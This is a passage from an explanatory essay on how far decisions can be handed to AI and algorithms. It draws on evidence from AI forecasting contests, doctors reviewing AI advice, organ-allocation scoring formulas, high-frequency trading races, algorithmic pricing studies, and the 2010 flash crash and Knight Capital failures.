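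The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Still, the forecasting record as a whole supports rough parity between AI and human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and AI forecasts are much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

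Jeffrey Liang, who developed the Cup's winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. If good forecasting is this cheap to build, a firm can get forecasts as good as its rivals' and still leave the decisions to its directors.

### When people review the machine's answer

Such a firm still needs its directors to use the advice well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the system was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things. The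 experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence of how good current systems are.

Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and a doctor overrides 15 of the 100. If she corrects 5 of its 10 errors but reverses 10 correct diagnoses, the total falls to 85. When there are only two possible answers, she improves the result only if more than half of her overrides are right, which gives researchers a way to measure the earlier break-even condition for review. As the system improves, it makes fewer errors for her to find, so she has to be more selective to meet that condition.

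Medical trials have found mixed results. In 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, did little better than those with only their usual resources, with median scores of 76% and 74%, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors faced harder choices about what to do next for a patient. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level GPT-4 reached alone, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on its advice. Both trials used a marking scheme to score answers to written cases, which leave out much of what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

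In a study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI system developed with OpenAI checked clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Penda and OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the study suggests that people can benefit from AI without giving up the choice, if they decide first and the AI reviews their decision. A company's board could do the same by writing its own plan before asking an AI system to find the flaws.

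People who review AI advice do worst when the advice is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model. For one group, they planted errors in the advice on half of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for doctors given error-free advice. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not protect them from the errors.

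The same weakness appears outside medicine. In February 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school named it "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains the term as giving up control of one's thinking and adopting the AI's judgement as one's own. This can go further than automation bias, because the person may never form a view to compare with the AI's.

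Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and most could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give correct answers on some puzzles and wrong ones on others. People chose to consult it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, people who had access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't. When it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

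In the third experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done. This improved their performance, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. The puzzles took minutes and the stakes were small, so a board considering a €30 million plant would presumably try harder. But the participants were in an easier position than a board, because they could have checked each answer with a little arithmetic and they learned quickly if they had made a mistake.

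### Why strategy is harder to score

All of these comparisons depend on having many similar cases. A formula for predicting reoffending needs the records of hundreds of former prisoners, but no comparable set of records exists for a strategic decision such as a German pump maker's entry into Brazil. In spring 2026, 99 questions were too few for Metaculus to tell whether its professional forecasters were better than the bots. Most firms would replace both their directors and their AI system before making that many strategic decisions.

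The results would also take longer to arrive. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while it might take ten years to find out whether the Brazilian plant succeeded. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years, though he acknowledged that competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

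Directors also need to know what would happen if they built the plant and what would happen if they didn't, which is a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

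Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Firms that enter Brazil may do well because they tend to enter during booms, so their success is weak evidence that entering now would help. To measure whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy computer game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This allows a comparison that a real firm never gets, but the game's rules are much simpler than an economy's.

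Forecasters also struggle when the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) that year, which the post counts as one of their failures. AI laboratories depend on this kind of forecast when they choose what to build next.

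Rivals make matters worse because they look for a system's weaknesses. A competitor may cut its prices once it learns how the pump maker's AI system makes decisions, whereas the price of Brent crude does not react to a forecaster's methods. Researchers found such a weakness in KataGo, a leading engine for Go, a board game at which machines are far stronger than people. They trained a program to search for flaws, and it found a way of encircling stones that KataGo misjudged. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents had hidden the flaw. Human strategists have such flaws too, but if many firms bought the same AI system, a rival that found one flaw could use it against all of them.

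Finally, strategy has no agreed score. Checkmate decides a chess game, but even forecasters have to choose between scoring rules. In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of Metaculus's questions, but the average score was close to a tie because the bots often won by larger margins. A pump maker also has to choose how to score its decisions. If one failed plant would bankrupt it, the directors should care more about avoiding large mistakes than about being right most often, and an AI system that is right more often than they are could still be the worse strategist.

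## Organ allocation, where people set the value tradeoffs and a formula decides

Company directors rarely write down how much profit they would give up to save one local job, but people who allocate donated organs have had to put numbers on similar tradeoffs because there are too few organs. In the United States, a published formula ranks the patients waiting for lungs. It is a statistical model, much simpler than the AI systems discussed so far, but the division of work is roughly the one Drexler recommends, since people choose the weights and the formula applies them. Setting the weights is a strategic decision because it guides thousands of later choices about who gets a lung. No rival network competes for the job, so the case tests only whether people can keep control of the value tradeoffs, not whether competition would force them to give it up.

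### How the lung score ranks patients

When a pair of lungs becomes available, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranks compatible patients by a score from 0 to 100. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient's doctors decline, the offer goes to the next patient. The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists eight components of the score. Their weights changed in May 2026.

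| Component | Who gets more points | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Patients likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | Patients likely to live longer in the five years afterwards | 25 | 23.6 |
| Childhood | Patients who joined the list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | Patients whose blood type suits few donors | 5 | 4.7 |
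| Antibodies | Patients whose immune system would reject many donors' lungs | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | Patients whose chest size suits few donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Past donation | Patients who once donated an organ themselves | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance | Patients whose hospital is near the donor's | 10 | 15 |

On each component the patient gets a rating between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. The survival rating is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the five years after a transplant, divided by 1,826. The urgency rating is

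(25^(1 − D/365) − 1) / 24

where D is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. This curve gets steeper as D falls. A patient whose D drops from 300 to 200 gains about 0.10, while one whose D drops from 200 to 100 gains about 0.25. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing for the network's board, explain that the committee chose a curve for reasons of fairness. A day's delay costs a patient who can wait four days a quarter of her remaining chance, but costs someone who can wait a hundred days only 1% of his. So the shape of the curve expresses a value tradeoff too, much as the pump maker's discount rate did.

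Ana and Ben are two invented patients. Ana can expect to live 100 days of the next year without a transplant, and her hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor. Ben can expect to live 200 days, and his is 40 miles away. Both can expect to live four of the five years after a transplant, and they are alike in every other way, so the remaining components can't affect their order. The table uses the current distance scale throughout, so only the weights differ.

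| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, distance weight 10 | 9.74 | 20.00 | 4.50 | 34.24 |
| Ben, distance weight 10 | 3.42 | 20.00 | 9.84 | 33.26 |
| Ana, distance weight 15 | 9.20 | 18.89 | 6.75 | 34.84 |
| Ben, distance weight 15 | 3.23 | 18.89 | 14.76 | 36.88 |

With a distance weight of 10, Ana gets the lungs. If the network raises that weight to 15 and shrinks the others in proportion, Ben gets them. The order reverses at a weight of about 11.6, even though the medical facts about both patients stay the same. The real change in May affected patients like Ana even more, because the network also adopted a new distance scale that falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. Under the old scale and weights, she would have led Ben by about four points.

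### How people chose the weights, and who changed them

Before 2023, the network sorted patients into 36 classes, mostly by distance, blood type and age, and ranked them within each class. A patient 251 miles from the donor could lose to a much healthier one at 249 miles. These rules contained a value tradeoff, but nobody had seen it as a number until analysts worked out which weights would best reproduce the rules for adult donors. Closeness to the donor counted for 81% of the score and medical priority for only 10%.

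The network's lung committee then asked patients, doctors and the public to compare the goals in pairs, and 196 people responded. They favoured weights of about 10% for efficient placement and 20% for children, and the committee adopted both. They also favoured about 12% for past organ donors, but the committee chose 5% because such patients are very rare and a higher weight would have taken points from the other goals.

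The committee used simulations to compare the effects of different weights. According to Miller and Alcorn, the old rules led to 435 waiting-list deaths in the simulation. With equal weights on urgency and survival and a 10% weight on distance, deaths fell to 260 and the typical lung travelled 353 miles. Raising the distance weight to 20% reduced the typical distance to 236 miles, but deaths rose to 280. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival, with distance at 10%, would have reduced waiting-list deaths to 231. The committee still chose equal weights, which did best on a combined measure of survival before and after transplant.

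The committee proposes changes and the network's board decides, within goals set by federal law. In November 2025 the two disagreed. Organ recovery organisations had increasingly been skipping patients on the ranked list, partly because working through offers to many distant hospitals takes hours. A government representative told the committee that about 15% of lungs were allocated out of order in 2024 (OPTN, 2025). The agency wanted a higher distance weight to make the list easier to follow. Twelve committee members recommended leaving the weights alone while they watched the trend. When asked which change they would choose if they had to, nine chose the 15% option for the distance weight and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure. The change will lapse after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent, according to OPTN's *Update on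 Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

In one respect, this case strongly supports the claim that people can keep control of the value tradeoffs. People set the weights, disliked some results, and changed the weights, which changed the rankings. The skipped patients complicate this, because staff who bypass the list actually hold some of the authority that the formula appears to have.

### What the UK's liver score counted

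The UK has a similar scheme for livers, but its most disputed tradeoff was harder to see. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. The aim, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, is to give each liver to the patient likely to benefit most from it. The score is the estimated time a patient would live over the next five years with the transplant, minus the estimated time without it.

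Suppose that over the next five years, a 65-year-old man would live 1 year without a liver transplant and 4 with it, a gain of 3 years, while a 30-year-old woman would live 2.5 years without it and 4.8 with it, a gain of 2.3. He gets the liver if the score counts only those five years. Over twenty years, he would gain 9 years (from 1 to 10) and she would gain 12 (from 4 to 16), so she would get it if the score counted all twenty. These figures are invented, but they show how a five-year limit can work against young patients. They often survive longer without a transplant, so they have less to gain within five years, and the score doesn't count the decades they might gain later.

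Statisticians have good reasons to stop at five years, since they have less data on longer periods and medicine changes. But stopping there also leaves a young person's later decades out of the calculation, and nobody voted on that value judgment. In a 2024 modelling study, Attia and colleagues found that the predicted benefit rose with age. PSC Support (2025), a charity for people with a bile duct disease, quotes the study as finding that some older patients who did not meet the minimum criteria for listing had a higher predicted benefit than many severely ill younger ones.

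Some patients with liver cancer also ranked low. One likely reason is that surgeons accept cancer patients only while their tumours are small, when their livers may still work fairly well. A model may then predict that they will survive for some time without a transplant, so the benefit of one looks small. PSC Support and other patient groups say that monitoring revealed an unintended effect on these patients and led to an adjustment. In September 2025 the groups were still asking whether the adjustment had worked and calling for action on age.

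NHS Blood and Transplant had made other corrections too. It updated the model's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after committee discussions, it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, even though this factor was statistically significant. The NHS has also begun to prioritise people whose chronic liver disease suddenly leads to organ failure. They are often young adults, and 70% of them used to die within 28 days, according to the British Liver Trust.

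The American lung committee faced the same technical choice and handled it more openly. It switched from counting one year of survival after transplant to counting five, after some survey respondents objected that one year was too short and analysts found they could predict five years with similar confidence. In the lung score, the longer period helps the young, because most patients of any age survive the first year, while five-year survival differs more by age. In HRSA's worked examples, a 16-year-old gets 21.3 points for expected survival and a 69-year-old gets 16.4. Two transplant directors in Florida, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, objected that the score already disadvantages older patients with scarred lungs. A five-year period can therefore favour the old in one formula and the young in another, so people who approve it without seeing such examples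 may not know which tradeoff they have made.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give a general reason to expect people to keep setting the value tradeoffs. They separate prediction, which estimates what will happen, from judgment, which determines how much each outcome is worth. They argue that when AI lowers the price of prediction, people will use more of it and need more judgment to act on it, just as people buy more sugar when coffee gets cheaper.

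Lung allocation fits this argument. People first had to decide how many miles of transport were worth a day of life when the network moved from sorting patients into broad classes to estimating each patient's survival in days and combining everything into one score. But judgment can become more valuable without more people exercising it. One set of weights now ranks every patient in the country, so a few board members may have gained influence over tradeoffs that individual doctors once made case by case.

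The argument also depends on prediction being fully separable from judgment. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that it isn't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

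Suppose the lung network suspects that its new weights are causing extra deaths. If keeping a harmful policy is nine times as bad as reversing a harmless one, the board should reverse the policy once the chance of harm exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait until the chance exceeds 50%. An analyst who reports "no evidence of harm" has already chosen such a threshold.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report that the chance of harm is 20% and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that a scientist who reports 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 20%. Jeffrey's reply helps in practice, because a board that gets a probability can apply its own threshold. It helps less with choices made while building the model. When a patient's test result is missing, for example,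 the lung formula sometimes fills in a normal value and sometimes the value least favourable to the patient. A board that sees only the final score cannot undo that choice.

At its November 2025 meeting, the lung committee mostly argued about how much evidence was enough. The simulation showed slightly more deaths on the waiting list under the option the board later adopted, but the increase was within the margin of error. Some members wanted three to six more months of data. The government representative thought two months would be enough to judge the effects of a change. Another specialist warned that deaths on the list are too rare for a short trial to detect a difference. More computing power would have narrowed the margin of error, but the committee would still have had to decide whether to treat an uncertain increase in deaths as no increase.

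People also often discover their tradeoffs only when they see a particular case, as Lee's chief executive did when she looked at the blueprint. A commenter on the network's proposal recalled that transplant rates for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly after the lung score took effect in 2023. The network gave those patients more points that September. It also keeps a review board for patients whom the score seems to rank wrongly. If people can learn what they want only by looking at results, they have to keep reading individual cases after they set the weights, even though a good formula makes it tempting to stop.

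### Could AI predict the weights as well?

A supporter of delegation could answer that people's values can be predicted too. If an AI system could accurately predict what patients and doctors would conclude after careful thought, it could set the weights itself and update them more often than a committee can.

The evidence from 2025 does not support handing over this work yet. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Hosseini and Khanna gave language models choices between kidney patients and compared the answers with people's. The models weighted the patients' characteristics very differently than people did. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Training them on a few human answers often brought their choices closer to people's, so some of this gap may be easy to close.

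Peng, Toubia and colleagues tested predictions about individuals in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They gave language models a lot of earlier survey data about particular people, then asked the models and the people the same new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the matching model's averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Detailed personal data helped the models tell people apart, but hardly improved predictions of anyone's exact answer. Most of the questions were not about life and death, and newer models may do better.

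Even with better models, researchers would still have to decide what the models should predict. In a 2024 study, Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions about kidney patients ten times in two weeks, and on controversial cases people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about such choices in 2025, some changed their minds and some said they had not thought enough to be confident. A system trained on first answers would learn opinions that the same people might give up after an hour's discussion. To train it on considered views, researchers would need answers from people who had thought the matter through, and they would have to make another value judgment about how much discussion is enough, with whom, and using which facts.

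The lung weights show how much a committee's decision can differ from a prediction of survey answers. A system that predicted the survey perfectly would have given past organ donors 12%. The committee gave them 5% after looking at how much the higher weight would disadvantage other patients. The committee may have been wrong, but predicting the survey could not have shown whether it was.

### Who has the right to decide

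Even if an AI system could predict people's considered views perfectly, many people would still object to letting it set the weights, because the legitimacy of a decision depends on who makes it as well as on what they decide. An accurate election forecast, for example, does not entitle the predicted winner to take office. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks separately whether those who hold power use it for good ends, whether they follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to hold it.

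Reactions to the new lung weights suggest that people care about all three. Many critics expected more deaths, but they also complained that the board had overruled its own specialists and skipped the usual public comment period. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to the network in February to ask for an explanation. LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs, supported the aim of placing organs more efficiently, and focused its comment to OPTN on how the board's decision differed from the committee's advice. These complaints about procedure would have remained even if the board had found the ideal weight.

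The argument from legitimacy has a weakness, though, because nobody elected the lung committee and 196 volunteers are a poor sample of the public. An AI system that predicted the views of every patient on the list, including those too ill to fill in a survey, might represent patients better than the committee or the volunteers. This is a good reason to give a committee such predictions, but a weaker reason to let them take effect without a committee's approval, because patients can question a committee, demand its reasons and press for different members. They can do the same with an AI system only if some person remains responsible for what it decides.

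The committee's process also took three and a half years, from its first concept paper in August 2019 to the new score taking effect in March 2023. The network could spend that long on surveys, simulations and public comment because no competitor was allocating the same lungs faster.

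## Electronic trading and automated pricing, where slower firms lose

Financial markets are the clearest case of firms that had to hand decisions to machines or leave a line of business. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks arranged most trades. Computers now arrange almost all trades on the major exchanges, and most investors pay less to trade than they did then. Drexler counts trading among the tactical decisions where speed determines the outcome, and a single trade is certainly tactical. But these markets also show how competition presses firms to delegate, and which decisions they have not been pressed to hand over.

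### How a slow trader loses

A market maker is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the gap between its two prices. Suppose a fund tracks an index of American shares, and a market maker offers to buy shares in the fund at £100.00 and sell them at £100.02. The price of futures on that index then jumps in Chicago, which makes a share in the fund worth £100.10. Every firm that watches the Chicago price now knows that the market maker's offer to sell at £100.02 is stale.

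The market maker sends the exchange a message cancelling its offer, while ten rivals send orders to buy at £100.02. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. The market maker loses nothing if its cancellation arrives first, but if any of the ten orders beats it, the market maker sells shares for 8p less than they are worth, losing £400 on 5,000 shares. To earn that back from its 2p gap, it has to buy and resell 20,000 shares.

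A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so a human market maker would always lose the race to update prices before computerized rivals trade on the old ones. A computer racing ten equally fast rivals would still win only one race in eleven. Market makers cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which raises costs for everyone who trades with them.

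*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied one trade, between an index future in Chicago and a fund tracking the same index in New York. The typical opportunity to profit from a difference between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed, although firms had spent heavily on speed. One company laid a cable between the two cities for about $300 million to save three milliseconds on the round trip. The paper valued the trade at roughly $75 million a year and concluded that competition had raised the speed a firm needed to win without reducing the profit available.

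The prize for being fastest was harder to measure across a whole market, because ordinary exchange records show who traded but not who tried and failed. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. These include failed orders and cancellations that came too late, so they also show who lost each race.

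A typical large British share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), a margin at least 20,000 times shorter than a human reaction time. These races made up about 22% of trading volume in the hundred largest companies. The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth lost money within a second, but together they were worth around £60 million a year in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

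Six firms won 82% of the races, but not all the slower firms disappeared. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that race winners took. They can survive by charging a wide enough gap between their buying and selling prices, but they also use computers. Competition made delegation necessary for firms that quote prices all day, but ordinary investors are under much less pressure. The races cost them about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50p on £10,000, so a pension fund that takes a month to choose its shares has little reason to let a machine choose them faster.

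### Pricing software in shops and petrol stations

Retailers also react to each other's prices, but much more slowly than traders, and they lose less by being slow. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online sellers in the United States. Two sellers changed their prices within the hour, one daily, and two weekly. For the same products, the daily seller charged 10% more than the fastest seller, and the weekly sellers charged about 30% more.

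The economists explain this with a model. If a weekly seller cuts its price on Sunday, a faster rival undercuts it within an hour and keeps the lower price all week. The cut would win few customers, so the weekly seller doesn't make it. The fast seller then needs to charge only a little less to attract most buyers. Both can end up charging more than if they had set prices at the same time. Fitted to the allergy market, the model implies that differences in speed and automation raise average prices by 5% and sellers' profits by 10%, and make buyers 4% worse off.

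The faster firm gains more, but the slower one may gain too. In the model, each firm prefers being faster or slower than its rival to matching its speed, so a firm may choose to stay slow. This only weakly supports the claim that competition forces firms to speed up. Cost does not explain why firms stay slow, at least for small sellers. MacKay and Brown told the UK's competition authority that one supplier charged $249 a month for software that reacts to rivals within 90 seconds, and $79 a month for software that changes prices hourly.

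In Brown and MacKay's later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), the fast firm has more power. It commits to a rule that quickly punishes its rival for charging less than a target price. Even though the rival considers only its current profit, it does best by charging more. The fast firm can earn more than its share of what the two would make by colluding, and buyers can end up worse off than under collusion. This result is theoretical and assumes that the fast firm sticks to its rule for some time.

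Quick reactions can raise prices even when both sellers have the same software. Suppose two sellers share 60 customers, each willing to pay up to 4, and have no costs. If both charge 4, each earns 120 a round. If one cuts its price to 3, it takes every customer and earns 180. If its rival's software responds by charging 1 in the next round, and the first seller matches that, each earns 30. Over the two rounds, the seller that cut its price earns 210, but it would have earned 240 by staying at 4. If the rival took ten rounds to notice, the cut would be very profitable. Fast software shortens the time during which a price cut is profitable, so sellers can keep prices high without discussing them.

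The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing. In a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that the team tracked four signs: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

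Stations that buy software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The team therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. Stations in those places began matching rivals' price cuts immediately, but followed price rises no faster than before.

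This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any company behaved illegally. It also counts against the idea that rivals forced the holdouts to adopt. If one of two neighbouring stations bought the software, its margin didn't rise until the other bought it too. The prospect of a shared gain at their customers' expense gave both stations a reason to delegate.

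That gain depends on people leaving the software alone. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people played the 60-customer game described above. A third set every price themselves, another third could hand pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could get the algorithm's recommendations and override them. The algorithm had learned to charge 4 and to punish any rival that didn't.

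Between 45% and 86% of players adopted the pricing algorithm, depending on the game and the group, and adoption was higher where they could override it. By the fifth and last game, the average market price was about 3.1 among people without the algorithm, 2.7 where players could delegate fully, and 2.2 where they could override. Two algorithms playing each other always charged 4, but many players declined to adopt the algorithm, undercut it or overrode it. Prices were much lower when players could override the algorithm, which benefited buyers, although the sellers had kept the final say for their own sake. The players were not pricing managers, however, and according to Clark and Ershov, software developers say that most of their customers let the system run without intervening.

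### The delegation game

A game between two firms can illustrate the pressure on trading firms. Each cell gives the first firm's profit, then its rival's, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps people in charge | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| First firm delegates | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

Delegating raises the first firm's profit from 10 to 14 if the rival keeps people in charge, and from 4 to 8 if the rival also delegates. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate. Each then earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. Together they lose 4 units of profit to cables, engineers and other costs of the race. Neither firm can recover its share by going back to human traders on its own, because its profit would fall from 8 to 4.

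Now suppose that delegating brings an expected accident cost of x, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Before that cost, delegating gains a firm 4 whether or not its rival delegates, so each firm will delegate as long as x is below 4. At x = 3, both firms still delegate, though each earns 5, half of what it would earn if both kept people in charge.

The threshold rises if outsiders bear part of an accident's cost. A firm that pays a quarter of the cost will delegate unless x exceeds 16. At x = 12, each firm pays 3 and keeps a profit of 5, while its system costs outsiders 9. Together, the two firms earn 10 and outsiders lose 18. If outsiders bear the whole cost, the firms will delegate however large x is.

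Petrol stations face different payoffs. A station that adopts automated pricing alone earns about what it did before, so each station might earn 10 if only one adopts and 12 if both do. The sellers don't regret adopting and have no reason to ask for a rule that would free them from it. Their customers do have a reason to ask for one, but they don't decide whether stations adopt.

### The crash of 2010 and Knight Capital

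Two accidents show how large these costs can be. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A joint report that September by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, said that an investment company had begun to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market. It used a program that sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

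High-speed firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings changed by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster, and it finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

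The fall spread to individual shares as firms withdrew, and some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel, and economists still disagree about how much blame each party deserves. On the regulators' account, though, a person chose to sell and chose the program, but the program sold faster as the market fell without anyone deciding that it should.

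Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, technicians had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. Instructions meant for the new software accidentally switched on an old function that was still on the eighth. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market, and Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

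Knight's staff kept final authority throughout but could not use it well. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

Regulators tightened safeguards in response to both accidents. Within weeks of the 2010 crash, they introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. That November, the SEC required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. Knight was the first firm it punished under this rule, with a fine of $12 million. In 2014 the SEC imposed stricter testing on exchanges and other important venues, though not on brokers like Knight.

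Firms did not go back to human traders after either accident. The London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured took place three years after Knight's loss. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, another high-speed trading firm. Given the game, it is unsurprising that firms kept using automated trading. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $460 million, the expected cost is $4.6 million a year, far less than a large market maker would give up by leaving the business. Knight also bore most of its own loss, so its competitors had good reason to test their software but little reason to stop using it.

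### Rules that make speed less valuable

A rule can also change the payoffs. If the only firm to delegate earned 9 instead of 14, and its slower rival earned 9 instead of 4, neither would gain by delegating. Exchanges and governments have tried several ways to reduce the reward for speed.

Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. During the 2010 crash, the Chicago exchange's system automatically halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed. This suggests the halt helped, but prices might have recovered without it. On 24 August 2015, the newer breakers paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and the pauses made some funds harder to value. Breakers limit the damage from fast trading, but being faster than other firms in normal trading remains as profitable as before.

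Speed bumps delay orders by a fixed or random time. They protect a market maker only if they delay the firms trying to take its stale offers but not its own changes to those offers, because an equal delay leaves the faster firm ahead. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds but updates certain resting orders without delay. In 2015, Canada's TSX Alpha introduced a speed bump that didn't apply to some orders placed by market makers. One academic study found that this raised trading costs across the wider Canadian market, while researchers at the Bank of Canada found no such effect.

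Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which an exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would nearly always arrive before the batch closed. Even if it didn't, the ten rivals would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards £100.10. A 10-microsecond advantage would matter only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen 0.01% of the time.

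Aquilina and colleagues estimate, from a calculation rather than a trial, that a design of this kind would cut the market's trading costs by 17%. Exchanges have been slow to try such designs. They profit from the present system by selling fast connections and data, and the firms that win the race profit from it too. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batches with continuous trading. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also predicted that batches would make small crashes less likely.

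Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would end the race for microseconds, but they wouldn't bring back human traders, because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to read a price and respond. For people to make the trading decisions again, an exchange would have to hold auctions minutes apart, and investors who wanted to trade sooner would probably go elsewhere.

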